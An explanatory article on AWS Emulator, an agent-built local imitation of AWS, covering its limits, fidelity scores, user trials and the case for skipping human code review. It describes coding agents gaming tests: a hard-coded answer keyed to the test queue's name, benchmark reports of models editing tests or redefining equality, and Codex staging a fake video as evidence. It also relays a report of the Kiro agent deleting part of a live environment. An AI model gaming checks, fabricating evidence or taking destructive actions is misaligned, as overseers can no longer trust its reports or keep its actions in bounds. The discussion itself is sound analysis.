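The poster shop's website can use the same address. When a customer places an order, the website calls SendMessage, and AWS's programming library turns the call into a web request. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: 127.0.0.1:9297
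Authorization: AWS4-HMAC-SHA256 Credential=EMULATOR.../us-east-1/sqs/...
X-Amz-Target: AmazonSQS.SendMessage

{"QueueUrl": "...", "MessageBody": "print poster 17"}
```

The emulator first identifies the service the request is for. On real AWS, the host name usually shows this, because SQS and S3 have different addresses. On the laptop, all the services share one address, so the emulator looks at the rest of the request. In this request, the X-Amz-Target line contains both the service and the operation. S3 requests have no such line, and their operation depends on the web method and the path. For example, a PUT request to a path made up of a bucket and a file name stores a file. The API models specify these patterns for each service, and InfoQ reports that AWS generated the local endpoint from the models.

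If signature checking is on, the emulator also confirms that the sender holds the matching secret key. It then finds the queue in its memory, adds the job and sends back a message identifier and a checksum in the format SQS uses. The shop's library reads the reply as it would read one from Amazon. When the worker later sends ReceiveMessage to the same address, the emulator returns the job from the queue. patricet found that replies take milliseconds.

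If the emulator doesn't support an operation, it returns the web error code 501, which means "not implemented". This is much better than a false success because, if the shop's code reports the error, the developer knows at once that the emulator is to blame. But if the emulator supports an operation and gets its behavior wrong, it returns an ordinary reply instead of a 501, and the fidelity scores suggest that this is common.

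Solovei's main complaint was that the running container didn't log the requests it received. A developer who wants to know what the worker did has to query the emulator afterwards. Neagle (2026) points out in *AWS Emulator is here. Here’s what LocalStack users need to know* that LocalStack offers a web page for browsing resources.

### Sending only some requests to the emulator

A developer can send different services' requests to different addresses. AWS's *Service-specific endpoints* shows a settings file that sends only S3 requests to a local address. Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, also lets developers set an address for each service. Solovei's Terraform settings gave the emulator's address separately for each of eight services.

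If the list is incomplete, a test can send requests to Amazon's real services. For example, if the shop's developer lists S3 but forgets SQS, a test using real keys puts its jobs in a real queue, where the real worker may print them. The emulator's odd-looking keys protect against this, because Amazon doesn't recognise them and would reject the request.

Solovei also had to make Terraform put the bucket's name in the path of the address, as in `https://127.0.0.1:9297/poster-photos`. Real S3 addresses usually begin with the bucket's name, as in `poster-photos.s3.amazonaws.com`, but a numeric address can't have a name in front of it.

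### What disappears when the emulator stops

The emulator keeps its queues, files and settings in memory and loses them all when it stops. If the shop's worker crashes during a test, its jobs are safe because the emulator holds the queue and is still running.

This is convenient for most tests because each run starts with an empty cloud and nobody has to delete leftovers. But a test that needs existing data must create it every time, and the records that some tools keep can become outdated. Terraform, for example, keeps a list of the resources it has created. After a restart, the list from Solovei's trial would contain 15 resources that no longer exist, and Terraform would have to create them again.

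Memory also limits the size of a test. Solovei notes that the limit proposed in AWS's documentation is two gigabytes for the container. If the shop's test uploads 100 photographs of 30 megabytes each, the files alone take up three gigabytes. Assuming the emulator holds uploaded files in memory like everything else, it would exceed the limit, and Docker would probably shut it down, which would end the whole test.

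Developers can run several copies of the emulator at once, each with its own port, keys and stored data. Two tests can then both use a queue called `print-jobs` without receiving each other's messages. For tests written in Rust, Hermes describes an embedded mode that gives each test process its own emulator, so many tests can run in parallel.

### Regions and accounts

AWS divides its data centres into geographical areas called Regions, and most services keep each Region's resources separate. Developers still choose a Region when they use the emulator. The identifiers of Solovei's resources contained `us-east-1`, the code for Northern Virginia. However, EconoTimes reports that the emulator does not model behaviour that spans multiple Regions or accounts.

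Suppose the poster shop sets up S3 to copy every picture from Virginia to Ireland as a backup. The shop's developers can use the emulator to test the upload, but not whether the copy arrives. They also can't use it to test whether a printing firm with its own AWS account can fetch the shop's pictures. This arrangement is common between companies and easy to get wrong.

### Services that need a real engine

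AWS says the emulator is strongest on control-plane requests, which set up and configure a resource such as a queue or a database. EconoTimes adds that support varies by service for data-plane requests, which use the resource, for example by sending a message or looking up a record.

For example, an emulator can use stored text alone to accept a request to create a cache in ElastiCache, Amazon's in-memory data service, and return a convincing description of it. But for the shop's website to save a customer's basket in that cache, a program has to hold the basket and return it. The emulator's version of ElastiCache gained such a program, a Redis engine, in the emulator's first week.

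Running a real engine is probably also more reliable, because the agents don't have to reproduce every Redis command themselves. This approach won't work for every service, since Amazon runs many of them on software it doesn't publish.

Renting a virtual computer from EC2 is even harder to imitate. An emulator can return an identifier for the new machine, but the developer also needs a machine to log in to. Antithesis says it looks forward to testing EC2 machines, multiple Regions and native versions of Lambda, the AWS service that runs short pieces of code on demand. Solovei created a Lambda function, but that is a control-plane request and doesn't prove that the function's code would run.

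### Permissions that only the real cloud checks

The most serious of the documented limits concerns Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS service that decides who may do what. A company writes its rules in policies. The poster shop's worker might have this one:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["sqs:ReceiveMessage", "sqs:DeleteMessage"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:sqs:us-east-1:123456789012:print-jobs"
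}
```

The worker can receive and delete jobs from the queue. IAM denies any action that no policy allows, so the worker can't do anything else.

The developer fixes the double-printing fault by making the worker send ChangeMessageVisibility whenever a large poster needs more time. The emulator does not evaluate IAM policies as AWS does, so it may well accept the new request. The local test prints one poster and passes, and the developer releases the new worker.

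On AWS, Amazon refuses the request because the policy doesn't include ChangeMessageVisibility. If the worker ignores the error and keeps printing, the job reappears after 30 seconds and the customer pays for two posters. The shop still has the original fault, even though the developer corrected and tested the code. Adding the permission to the policy would fix this, but only a test on real AWS, with the same permissions as the live worker, would reveal that it is missing.

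Turning on the emulator's signature check doesn't help, because a signature proves who sent a request but doesn't determine what the sender may do. The term in the program's own log, "request authentication", is therefore more accurate than Solovei's description of `-a off` as disabling authorisation.

Going by AWS's wording, the emulator may also apply some policies partly or differently, so a local refusal is not conclusive either. patricet advises using the emulator alongside a pre-production environment (a full trial copy of the application on real AWS), not in place of one.

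AWS also tells developers not to use the emulator for production or security testing. A shop that ran on it would lose its orders at the first restart. A security tester who found that strangers can't open customers' pictures on the emulator still wouldn't know whether they can open them in the real bucket.

The emulator itself can also be exposed to other machines. In Solovei's trial, it displayed a warning at startup that other machines able to reach port 9297 could call it, and with signatures off it would have carried out their requests. The suggested fix is to make the emulator listen only on 127.0.0.1, which works for a Linux package. Inside a Docker container, that address refers to the container itself, so the laptop couldn't connect either. Docker users can instead use `-p 127.0.0.1:9297:9297` in the start command, which opens the port only to their own computer.

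### A test area for coding agents

An agent asked to tidy up the poster shop's storage might delete the bucket that holds customers' photographs. In a real account, the shop could lose those photographs for good. On the emulator, the agent sees that the list of buckets is empty and the website has stopped working, then restarts the emulator and tries something else.

Antithesis tried this with lakeFS, a program that keeps successive versions of large data sets and is built on S3 and DynamoDB, an AWS database. Kiro ran lakeFS against the emulator inside Antithesis's test system, which can't use the real cloud because it has no network access. Kiro found several bugs in lakeFS version 1.88.0 and wrote fixes for them. One bug lost data, and another could damage a saved version when a user copied a change from it. The lakeFS team had independently found and fixed the second, which is good evidence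 that it was a real bug and not a fault in the emulator. However, Antithesis was promoting its product, and it does not say in its post how many false alarms Kiro had to discard.

patricet writes that an agent can work this way "without ever touching a real account". That depends on how the developer sets up the computer. The emulator provides a separate cloud for the agent but does nothing to confine the agent itself. Many developers keep real AWS keys in a file on their laptops, and an agent that can read the file can reach the live account simply by leaving out the local address. A safer arrangement is to run the agent and the emulator together in a container that holds no real keys and has no route to AWS.

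The IAM limit affects agents more than people, because agents rely on error messages to correct their work. An agent that forgets to give the worker permission for ChangeMessageVisibility may get no error from the emulator and so have no reason to recheck the policy.

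## How closely the emulator matches real AWS

The fidelity score is the share of Amazon's fidelity tests that a given version of the emulator passes. Apart from the limits described in AWS's documentation, it is the best published guide to how the emulator differs from real AWS.

patricet's figure of 69.4 percent for 16 November means that nearly a third of the tests turned up a difference from real AWS. It's easy to misread. It does not mean that 69.4 percent of AWS's operations work, or that a developer's own test has a 69.4 percent chance of giving the right result.

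### What the score counts

The emulator passes a fidelity test only if it matches AWS on every request, and ryanvale lists error messages among the things that must match.

Suppose a test tries to receive a message from an SQS queue that doesn't exist. With an invented emulator reply, the comparison might look like this:

| Compared | Real AWS | Emulator | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status code | 400 | 400 | yes |
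| Error code | QueueDoesNotExist | QueueDoesNotExist | yes |
| Error message | The specified queue does not exist. | Queue not found. | no |
| Queues afterwards | none | none | yes |

The poster shop's worker would behave the same on the emulator and on real AWS, because sensible programs react to the error code and leave the message for humans to read. But if the comparison is as strict as ryanvale describes, the whole test fails and lowers the score as much as a test in which the emulator lost a customer's picture. So some of the failures behind the 69.4 percent are probably trivial, but a developer can't tell how many from the score alone.

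patricet's account of the score suggests a plain count, in which every test has the same weight and a service with many tests influences the score more than a service with few. Suppose Amazon had 600 tests for EC2, of which the emulator passed 300, and 25 for SQS, of which it passed all 25. The overall score would be 325 out of 625, or 52 percent. If Amazon instead worked out a score for each service and averaged the two, the result would be 75 percent. Neither number would be much use to the poster shop, which doesn't use EC2 and would meet no failures at all.

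A single score for more than 200 services doesn't show these differences. A developer who wants to know how well the emulator matches SQS will learn more from the SQS tests and the list of open bugs on GitHub than from that score.

### From 56.5 to 69.4 percent in five days

By patricet's figures, the share of tests passed rose from 56.5 to 69.4 percent in the five days after launch. If the tests stayed the same, the agents eliminated about three in ten failures.

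At that pace the emulator would have reached 100 percent around 28 November, but it probably didn't come close. On 29 November, Antithesis still said that it didn't fully emulate all of AWS's services. The early gains were probably the easiest, since fixing one thing that many tests depend on can turn dozens of failures into passes. The remaining work should include more of the services that need a real engine behind them, such as a database or a virtual computer.

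New tests can distort this trend, just as they can distort the comparison at the merge gate. Suppose the emulator passes 694 of 1,000 tests, which is 69.4 percent. The agents add 200 tests for features they haven't worked on yet, and the emulator passes 60 of them:

| | Passed | Tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 694 | 1,000 | 69.4% |
| New tests only | 60 | 200 | 30.0% |
| After | 754 | 1,200 | 62.8% |

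The score falls by 6.6 points although the emulator is no worse than before. If someone deleted 100 of the failing tests from the original 1,000, the score would rise to 77.1 percent, again with no change to the emulator.

The real improvement between 11 and 16 November could therefore be larger or smaller than 12.9 points. The code and tests are public, so an outsider could find out by running the launch-day tests on the later version, provided AWS keeps the old versions available.

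The rising score is also likely to overstate how quickly the emulator is improving for applications that do something unusual, because the agents look for faults with the same tests that produce the score. When they repair a failure, the score goes up, but behaviour that no test covers may be as wrong as before. Machine-learning researchers deal with this problem by keeping some test questions out of training, and Amazon could do the same by hiding some fidelity tests from the agents that change the code.

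Scores from different emulators are even harder to compare, because each maker chooses its own tests. For example, fakecloud, a free rival, advertises "true 100% conformance" on tests generated from the API models. Neagle quotes Waldemar Hummer, LocalStack's co-founder and chief technology officer, who said in AWS's launch announcement that emulator makers have an opportunity to establish "open testing standards". A common set of tests would help a lot, especially if someone other than the makers made the final decision on what to include.

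### Patrice Troutaud's 72 checks

The most useful outside measurement of the emulator from its first week is a hands-on article of 16 November by Patrice Troutaud, the developer who writes as patricet. Troutaud built "a small but complete application" and tried it on the emulator, first with AWS CLI commands and then with Terraform. Of 72 checks, 66 passed (92 percent). Troutaud wrote in the article's title that Terraform "still hits a wall".

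Troutaud recommends adopting the emulator now for everyday integration tests, which check that several parts of an application work together, but not yet for recreating a full infrastructure. The results seem to support this advice.

DEV Community, the site that hosts the article, labels it "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from a model correcting the grammar to a model writing most of the article. Language models sometimes produce plausible but wrong figures, so the label is a reason to look for a second source. Dobler provides one for the launch score, but Troutaud is the only source for the 66 out of 72.

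The emulator passed 92 percent of the 72 checks but 69.4 percent of Amazon's own tests. If the checks had been a random sample of those tests, it should have passed about 50 of the 72, and the odds of passing 66 or more would be below one in 100,000. So the checks were easier than Amazon's tests, and there are at least two reasons to expect that.

Applications mostly use the popular parts of AWS. The poster shop sends, receives and deletes messages thousands of times a day but may never list a queue's tags. Amazon's agents write tests from the API models, which cover obscure operations as thoroughly as popular ones. An ordinary application will therefore run into fewer of the emulator's faults than the full set of tests does.

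The other reason is arithmetic. A fidelity test passes only if all its requests match. Suppose each request has a 92 percent chance of matching AWS, and each test makes four requests:

0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.72

Only 72 percent of the tests would pass, although 92 percent of the requests matched. If Troutaud's checks each covered one result and Amazon's tests typically covered four, that difference alone would explain nearly all of the gap between the two figures, even if the checks and tests were equally difficult. This calculation is rough because faults tend to cluster (a service that fails the first request will probably fail the next one too). Still, a pass rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as a single test.

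### Why Terraform is harder to satisfy than the command line

Terraform makes many more requests than the application it sets up. Creating an S3 bucket with the CLI takes one request. Terraform sends that request and then reads back about a dozen of the bucket's settings, including its encryption, its tags and whether it keeps old versions of files. The poster shop's website never reads these settings, so an emulator can be good enough for the website but not for Terraform.

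Several kinds of difference can stop Terraform:

- The emulator doesn't support one of the requests and returns the error code 501. Terraform reports the error and doesn't create anything that depends on the resource.
- Terraform waits for a new resource, such as a database, to report that it is ready. If the emulator never changes the status from "creating", Terraform waits until it runs out of time.
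- The emulator leaves a setting out of its reply. Terraform concludes that somebody has changed the setting, and it offers to correct it every time it runs.

Larger set-ups are more likely to fail. If each resource has a 95 percent chance of working, a set-up with 15 resources will succeed 46 percent of the time, and one with 60 resources only 5 percent.

However, on 12 November Terraform created all 15 resources in Solovei's example at the first attempt. Their names and types suggest a small scheduled job: a private network with a subnet and a security group, a Lambda function, a rule that runs it on a schedule, and an alarm that reports the function's errors to a notification topic.

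Solovei tried the emulator one day after launch, when its score was probably still close to 56.5 percent. Troutaud's article appeared four days later and reported a score of 69.4 percent, yet Troutaud got stuck. The overall score evidently doesn't predict whether a particular Terraform set-up will work. The choice of resources probably explains the different outcomes better, and developers can test their own set-up in a few minutes.

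A successful run like Solovei's doesn't show whether the schedule would start the function or whether a failure would set off the alarm. To test the alarm, someone would have to make the function fail and check for the notification.

Terraform has a "plan" step that lists the proposed changes and an "apply" step that makes them. Often the plan looks fine but the apply fails, so Solovei wanted the emulator for running a trial apply between the two steps.

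This should catch some errors, such as an invalid combination of settings. But a freshly started emulator would miss both of the examples Solovei gives of the problem. In the first, the developer tries to create a bucket with a name that already exists. The emulator starts with no buckets, so the name is free there. In the second, the developer upgrades an existing PostgreSQL database from version 14 to version 18 without a necessary setting. The emulator has no existing database, so Terraform would create a new one with version 18. To reproduce either failure, the developer would first have to build a copy of the live set-up on the emulator and then apply the change to it. That takes two runs instead of one, and every resource in the live set-up has to work on the emulator.

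### Bugs that Kiro found in lakeFS

Unlike Troutaud and Solovei, who wanted to know whether the emulator worked, Antithesis largely assumed it did and used it to look for bugs in the data system lakeFS.

Antithesis's test system resembles the simulation that Amazon's engineers built for Alf. It runs a program in an environment it fully controls, so that it can repeat any run exactly, and tries many different inputs and failures. Besides the data loss and the damaged saved version, Antithesis lists a third bug that Kiro found in lakeFS, a failure to shut down cleanly.

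Antithesis's post gives independent confirmation for only one of the three bugs. For the damaged version, it links to a public correction, number 10592, that the lakeFS team had made independently. The links for the data loss and the shutdown problem both lead to the same public report, number 10627. The two could be one fault with two effects, since a program that stops at the wrong moment can lose data it hasn't saved yet, or Antithesis may have pasted the same link twice.

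A fault in the emulator can look like a fault in the program under test. For example, DynamoDB, where lakeFS can keep its records, lets a program update a record only if the record hasn't changed since the program read it. If two programs try this at once, one succeeds and the other gets an error and has to start again. If a faulty emulator ignored the condition and accepted both writes, the second would overwrite the first, and a tester would report a data loss in lakeFS that could not happen on AWS.

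There's no sign that this happened here. But finding bugs doesn't show that the emulator is very accurate, since a program that shuts down carelessly will do so even against a fairly crude imitation of S3. The trial shows that the emulator's S3 and DynamoDB were good enough to run lakeFS and expose at least one real bug. To learn more about accuracy, someone would have to repeat the failing runs on real AWS and count how many also fail there.

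Antithesis goes much further in its post, saying that its customers can now test their software knowing that "every interaction plays out exactly as it will in production". The published scores contradict this. Thirteen days before the post, the emulator differed from AWS in 30.6 percent of Amazon's own tests. The post is also an advertisement, ending with an invitation to talk to the firm's product experts, which gives developers another reason to disregard the word "exactly".

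### What a passing local test shows

ryanvale, who wrote about the emulator without installing it, gives the narrowest reading of a local pass: the current version of the emulator gave an acceptable reply to the current request. In practice a developer can usually conclude somewhat more. If the test sends two workers after one job and only one poster comes out, then the shop's code is consistent with one working version of SQS, and most of the silly mistakes (a misspelled queue name, a missing field, a reply that the program can't read) are gone.

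A passing test can mislead if the emulator is more lenient than AWS, as it is with IAM permissions. Even if the emulator is accurate, a passing test can mislead because the local cloud is smaller, faster or tidier than a real AWS environment.

A test can miss a bug because it uses too few files. S3 returns at most 1,000 file names in one reply, and a program has to ask for the next page to get the rest. Suppose the poster shop's developer adds a screen that lists all the pictures a customer has uploaded, but forgets to request the rest of the names. A test that uploads ten pictures would find all ten and pass, but a photographer with 1,400 pictures would see only 1,000. The test would also pass on real AWS, so the emulator isn't the cause. The emulator does let the developer run a better test for free, by uploading 1,001 tiny files to a laptop. ryanvale recommends that applications that depend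 on this paging have their own test for it.

The emulator's speed causes a different problem. After a developer creates an IAM role, a set of permissions that a program can take on, AWS needs a few seconds to copy it to all its servers. A script that uses the role before then may fail on AWS. An emulator that keeps everything in one computer's memory has no such delay unless the agents imitate it. Because it runs on one computer, replies that take milliseconds on a laptop also don't show how fast the shop will be when it's live, or how it will cope with a thousand orders an hour.

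This example uses invented numbers to show how far developers can trust a pass. Suppose the shop's developers make 200 changes in a year, and 20 of them contain a mistake in how the shop uses AWS. The local tests catch 15 of the 20. They also fail nine of the 180 good changes because of faults in the emulator.

| | Local test fails | Local test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Change has a mistake | 15 | 5 |
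| Change is good | 9 | 171 |

In this example, one change in ten has a mistake before testing. Of the 176 changes that pass, five have a mistake, or just under 3 percent. That is a big improvement for a few seconds' work, so an emulator with many gaps can still be worth having. A failure is less conclusive, because the emulator causes nine of the 24 failures, and a developer may spend an afternoon on each of those looking for a bug that isn't there.

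These proportions depend on which parts of AWS an application uses, so each team has to work out its own. ryanvale suggests listing the AWS behaviour the application relies on, including errors, and checking which parts the current fidelity tests cover. Tests of well-covered behaviour can run locally after each change, and the rest should stay on real AWS. The poster shop might run everything on the emulator during the day, then run the tests for permissions, new roles and the visibility timeout on real AWS once a night.

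## Whether tests can replace human code review

Most software companies use code review, in which a second programmer reads each change before it joins the main program. Amazon used no code review for AWS Emulator. A reviewer looks for mistakes and checks whether the change is safe, whether anyone will be able to work on the code later, and whether it does what somebody wanted. Tests can do some parts of this job better than a person can, but they can hardly do others.

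### The case for leaving people out

The emulator is meant to behave like AWS, and a fidelity test checks this by comparing it with the real service, such as SQS. A reviewer who reads the emulator's code for SQS's visibility timeout has to rely on their memory of how SQS behaves, which may be wrong.

Mistakes are also easy to correct. If a bad repair gets through the merge gates, a developer's test gives a wrong result, and the agents can fix the fault in the next version. In a talk this year on working with agents, AWS engineer Clare Liguori said that teams can move faster on decisions that are easy to reverse, according to the conference organiser's summary (AI Engineer, 2026). Most changes to an emulator are easy to reverse. But the damage can spread beyond the test. If the emulator wrongly passes the poster shop's worker, the shop releases it and a customer pays twice.

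If the agents fix 3,000 issues a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, Amazon would need about 63 full-time reviewers. The fidelity score suggested a slower pace in launch week, fewer than 800 newly passing tests a day, for which 17 would be enough. Amazon could afford either, so people could have read the code. But the agents would have had to wait for them, and someone who reads machine-written repairs all day probably doesn't read the last ones very carefully. According to the summary of Liguori's talk, running agents in parallel creates more work for reviewers, especially inexperienced ones.

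The most enthusiastic support comes from the programmer Luu in *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*. Luu has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no review produce "much higher quality than any review-reliant workflow I've seen". Luu has worked both with and without code review, but gives no figures and admits to a bias after ten years at a company whose testing methods happen to suit AI models.

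### Goldberg's colouring book and the engineer's job

Goldberg argues for giving agents tight boundaries, using a memory from kindergarten. The class had to draw the age of the dinosaurs together on one long roll of paper, and Goldberg, who was among the youngest and couldn't yet hold a crayon properly, spoiled a section. A well-defined area to fill in, inside a picture somebody else had planned, would have helped. Goldberg thinks agents fail for the same reason and need the same kind of help.

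The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see when a crayon has crossed a printed line, but an agent's mistake shows up only where the engineers or their tests have specified the correct behavior.

Goldberg also warns against concluding from a good weekend's work that AI can build anything, while allowing that it may eventually. The serious engineering went into the boundaries, so Goldberg still sees a need to supervise agents, but argues that engineers can do this by building checks instead of reading code.

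Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, introduces Sivasubramanian's essay as an account of how the engineer's work changes when agents write the code. Sivasubramanian begins with Alf, the locking service. Much of the hard work on Alf went into checking, and the engineers built tools that searched the simulation for bugs and problems at large scale.

Agents write both the emulator's code and its tests. That leaves people to decide what counts as correct and how the agents must prove it, which is roughly how Radar Digital describes the human role.

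However, Alf is a weak precedent for dropping review, because its simulation missed problems that later appeared on real servers, and the people doing the checking were familiar with the code they were checking.

### Security flaws and poor structure

A fidelity test compares how two systems respond to the same requests. It can miss a security flaw, which is often something extra that a program does while giving the right reply.

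On a Linux laptop, the emulator keeps its settings in `~/.aws/emulator/9297/`. The AWS CLI normally keeps a developer's real keys two folders up, in `~/.aws/credentials`. If an agent added a feature that saves a file under whatever name a request supplies, a request with the name `../../credentials` would overwrite the real keys. A similar feature for reading files could expose them. Every ordinary fidelity test would still pass, because no ordinary customer uses such a name.

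A reviewer with security training would probably spot this at once, since untrusted text in a file path is one of the first things they look for. An automatic scanner may catch it too, but without the promised post on security, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon's does.

Real AWS has no folder on a laptop, so it can't serve as a reference here. It also has no counterpart to the emulator's certificates, its usage reports or its choice of which machines may connect. A mistake in these parts could expose the developer's computer. They are presumably a small share of the code, so Amazon could have people review them and leave the 200 services to the agents.

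Reviewers also object to code that works but will be hard to maintain. Suppose 12 of the emulator's services each have their own timer, all with the same bug. An agent that fixes the SQS timer may not know about the other 11, and the tests may catch the bug in only a few of them. A human reviewer who had seen the second timer would have asked for a shared one. A related problem arose in Carlini's compiler, where new features kept breaking old ones.

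Structure may matter less when agents can write code this quickly, though. Kiro built its first version of SQS in 15 minutes, so the agents could throw away a badly organised service and rebuild it against the same tests. A decision that affects every service, such as keeping all data in memory, is harder to reverse.

### Scenarios that no agent thought of

The agents choose which scenarios to test as well as writing the code, so a gap in their knowledge can affect both.

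SQS issues a new handle each time it delivers a message. If the shop's first worker takes 40 seconds to print a poster, the job reappears after 30 seconds and a second worker receives it with a new handle. When the first worker finishes, it sends SQS a delete request with the old handle. AWS may accept that request without deleting the job. If the second worker then crashes, the job reappears and a third worker prints the poster again.

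Suppose an agent wrongly believes that any handle will delete a message. It builds the emulator that way and writes a deletion test with one worker and one handle. The test passes on AWS because deletion works as expected in that case. It also passes on the emulator, so it doesn't reveal the fault.

Running the tests on AWS can correct those that expect the wrong result, but it can't identify missing tests. A human reviewer could also miss the problem, though one who had previously had a bug caused by an old handle might ask about it.

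Amazon could find some of the gaps automatically. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on auditing the tests used to grade coding agents, recommends listing every name, option and behaviour in the specification and verifying that each one exists and works. The API models make the names and options easy to list, so an agent could find every operation and field that has no test. But that list would not reveal a missing test for old handles, because an old handle goes in the same field as a new one.

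Random testing, which programmers call fuzzing, would help more. A program generates thousands of odd sequences of requests, sends each to both AWS and the emulator, and reports any difference. Nobody has to think of the old handle in advance, because the program will eventually try one. Luu favours fuzzing as a default testing method, and it suits an emulator unusually well because AWS always provides the correct answer. Fuzzing would cost money, since every sequence has to run on real AWS. Amazon's launch posts don't mention fuzzing.

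### Code that passes without doing the job

A fault can also survive because the code suits the test too well. Suppose a fidelity test puts three jobs in a queue and asks SQS how many there are. This code passes:

```
fn message_count(queue: &Queue) -> usize {
    if queue.name.starts_with("fidelity-test") {
        return 3;
    }
    0
}
```

The code checks for the name of the test's queue and returns the stored answer without counting any messages. If the poster shop used the count to decide when to start another worker, it would always get zero on the emulator and never start one. A correct version would return `queue.messages.len()`, the number of messages in the queue.

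*TestJack* lists stored answers among the patterns to look for and recommends changing the input slightly to expose them. A second test with five jobs would be enough here. It also lists programs that implement only the few functions the tests call and leave the rest as stubs.

It can be hard to say what counts as cheating in an emulator. If a developer asks which types of virtual computer EC2 offers, for example, returning a stored copy of Amazon's list is the correct implementation.

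ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, measures how often agents take such shortcuts. Its tasks come from two standard collections of programming problems, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the instructions. In the original results, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one SWE-bench version.

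*Truthgate* (2026) reuses the LiveCodeBench tasks. It gives each agent the instructions, a file to complete, the test file and three attempts, with test results after each. It also lists the tricks that models used in the original study. Some edited the tests, and others redefined what "equal" means so that a wrong answer would count as equal to the right one. Others kept extra records between calls or wrote special code for the tested inputs.

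GPT-5 is an old model now, and the set-up differs from Amazon's. A fidelity test has already passed on AWS, so an honest solution exists in principle. Agents are probably most likely to cheat where a small program on a laptop can't realistically provide one, for example when a test logs in to a virtual computer. Anyone could catch an edited test by running it on AWS and seeing it fail, but that check wouldn't catch special code for the tested inputs.

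*SpecBench* (2026) comes closer to Amazon's situation. Its agents build a program over a long period from a general description, with visible tests that each check a single feature. The study measures how far an agent's score on those tests exceeds its success in meeting the whole specification. In a hypothetical example, a program that passes 98 percent of the visible tests but only 70 percent of a broader set would have a gap of 28 points.

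The agents in the study did about equally well on the visible tests, but their code had different gaps. A few agents had deliberately stored the tests' answers in a table. Others had built features that worked separately but didn't share data. In an emulator, for example, S3 could accept the customer's picture and SQS could hold jobs correctly, but the upload could fail to add a job to the queue even though the shop has set S3 to do so. Only a test that uses both services would reveal this bug.

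Hidden tests are the usual defence, and Amazon doesn't report any. The agents that change the code receive the failing tests, and the full set is on GitHub. Hiding some tests would not be a complete defence. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists reasoning about hidden tests and about how a grader will treat the final change among the warning signs in coding agents.

Amazon does have a partial substitute, perhaps unintentionally. The first team keeps writing new tests, and the existing code can't have been fitted to tests that didn't exist yet. The share of new tests that the emulator passes on their first run is therefore a fairer measure than the overall score. If that share were much lower than the overall score, either the new tests cover harder features or the old code is fitted too closely to the old tests. An outsider could tell which by changing the names and numbers in some old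 tests and rerunning them.

### Evidence from code that people did review

Luu's employer has a traditional workflow, in which people review every change. Luu built a system there that turns customers' support requests into proposed fixes. A person reviews each fix, and so far the company knows of no false positives. That is encouraging, but Luu doesn't say how many fixes the reviewers rejected, so the result may be due to them as much as to the agent.

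*The Structural Engineer's Other Job* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a problem that neither the tests nor human review caught. Meiklejohn built an app called Zabriskie with Claude Code. When a user says they are going to a show, the app should save this and post it to a feed that friends can see. The agent wrote the feature and its tests, in a project with more than 150 tests of the whole app. The tests passed, and Meiklejohn read the change and thought it looked right. A few days later, Meiklejohn noticed that the feed was quiet.

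Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had caused a bug. The agent produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser. Running the real program exposed the false evidence, which is an argument for Amazon's habit of going back to real AWS.

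Agents can usefully review code too. *The making of* (2026), about another agent-built AWS emulator called robotocore, describes adding four large features in a day. Four more agents then reviewed the features, found 35 bugs and wrote 300 new tests. However, agents built on the same model may share the same blind spots, and the account doesn't report what the reviewers missed.

These are anecdotes, and none compares reviewed and unreviewed versions of the same program. They suggest that reviewers are useful but, like tests, tend to miss when something that should happen doesn't.

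Engineers who tried AWS Emulator in its first week mostly complained about things other than the lack of human code review. Troutaud got stuck on Terraform, and Solovei wanted a log of requests. Engineers writing about unread code in general have objected more sharply. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that nobody can hand over their understanding to an AI, and that owning software depends on understanding it. Ewerlöf accepts only three cases in which people needn't read the code: prototypes that test an idea, software for one's own use, and cyber attacks. Goldberg's weekend prototype fit the first case, but the released emulator fits none of them.

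Goldberg's launch post, published six weeks later, doesn't mention Ewerlöf, but its colouring-book comparison can be read as a reply. Building an emulator involves few new decisions, and Amazon's engineers can understand how SQS should behave without reading the agents' copy of it. This argument works for the 200 services but not for the parts with no AWS equivalent.

### Who answers for a defect

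Suppose a fault in the emulator lets the double-printing bug through, and 300 customers pay twice. They will rightly complain to the shop, since AWS tells developers not to treat the emulator as a replacement for the cloud. The shop probably can't make anyone else cover the cost, because CC0 offers the code without a warranty, as most free software licences do, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

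Without human review, Amazon may have nobody who already understands a fault well enough to fix it. Normally, a company can ask the programmer who made a change or the colleague who approved it. With AWS Emulator, the session that wrote the code has ended and nobody approved it, so an engineer would have to start from the code, the commit history and a failing test. That is tolerable if agents can repair the fault in an hour. It would be worse for a security hole that attackers were already using, when people need to know quickly what else the same mistake affects.

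Tech Brew's *a vibe check for ai coding* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the agent Kiro caused several AWS outages, including a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after the agent deleted and recreated part of its environment. Amazon disputed the report and blamed human causes. The memo for a meeting about outages in March at first mentioned "GenAI-assisted changes", but according to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before the meeting.

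Amazon's position is that people are responsible when an agent breaks something on AWS. Whoever is right about the outages, that position implies that the people who designed the emulator's merge gates are responsible for what gets through them. That seems right, though the responsibility would mean more if Amazon published what the gates check.

### Why a bank or hospital could not copy this

Most of the conditions that make Amazon's choice defensible are missing from software that moves money or treats patients:

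| | AWS Emulator | A bank's payments or a hospital's drug orders |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | Real AWS, at any time | Written rules and expert judgement |
| First thing a fault harms | A developer's test | A customer's money or a patient |
| Remedy | A new version and another test run | Recovering the money, if possible; an overdose may do permanent harm |
| Data in the program | Mostly invented | Account details and medical records |

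A bank that is replacing an old system can check some of the new system's work against the old one, for example by feeding the same loans to both and comparing the interest. But matching the old system's results would also copy its mistakes, and it wouldn't show whether the new system is safe from thieves, who look for behaviour that no test covers.

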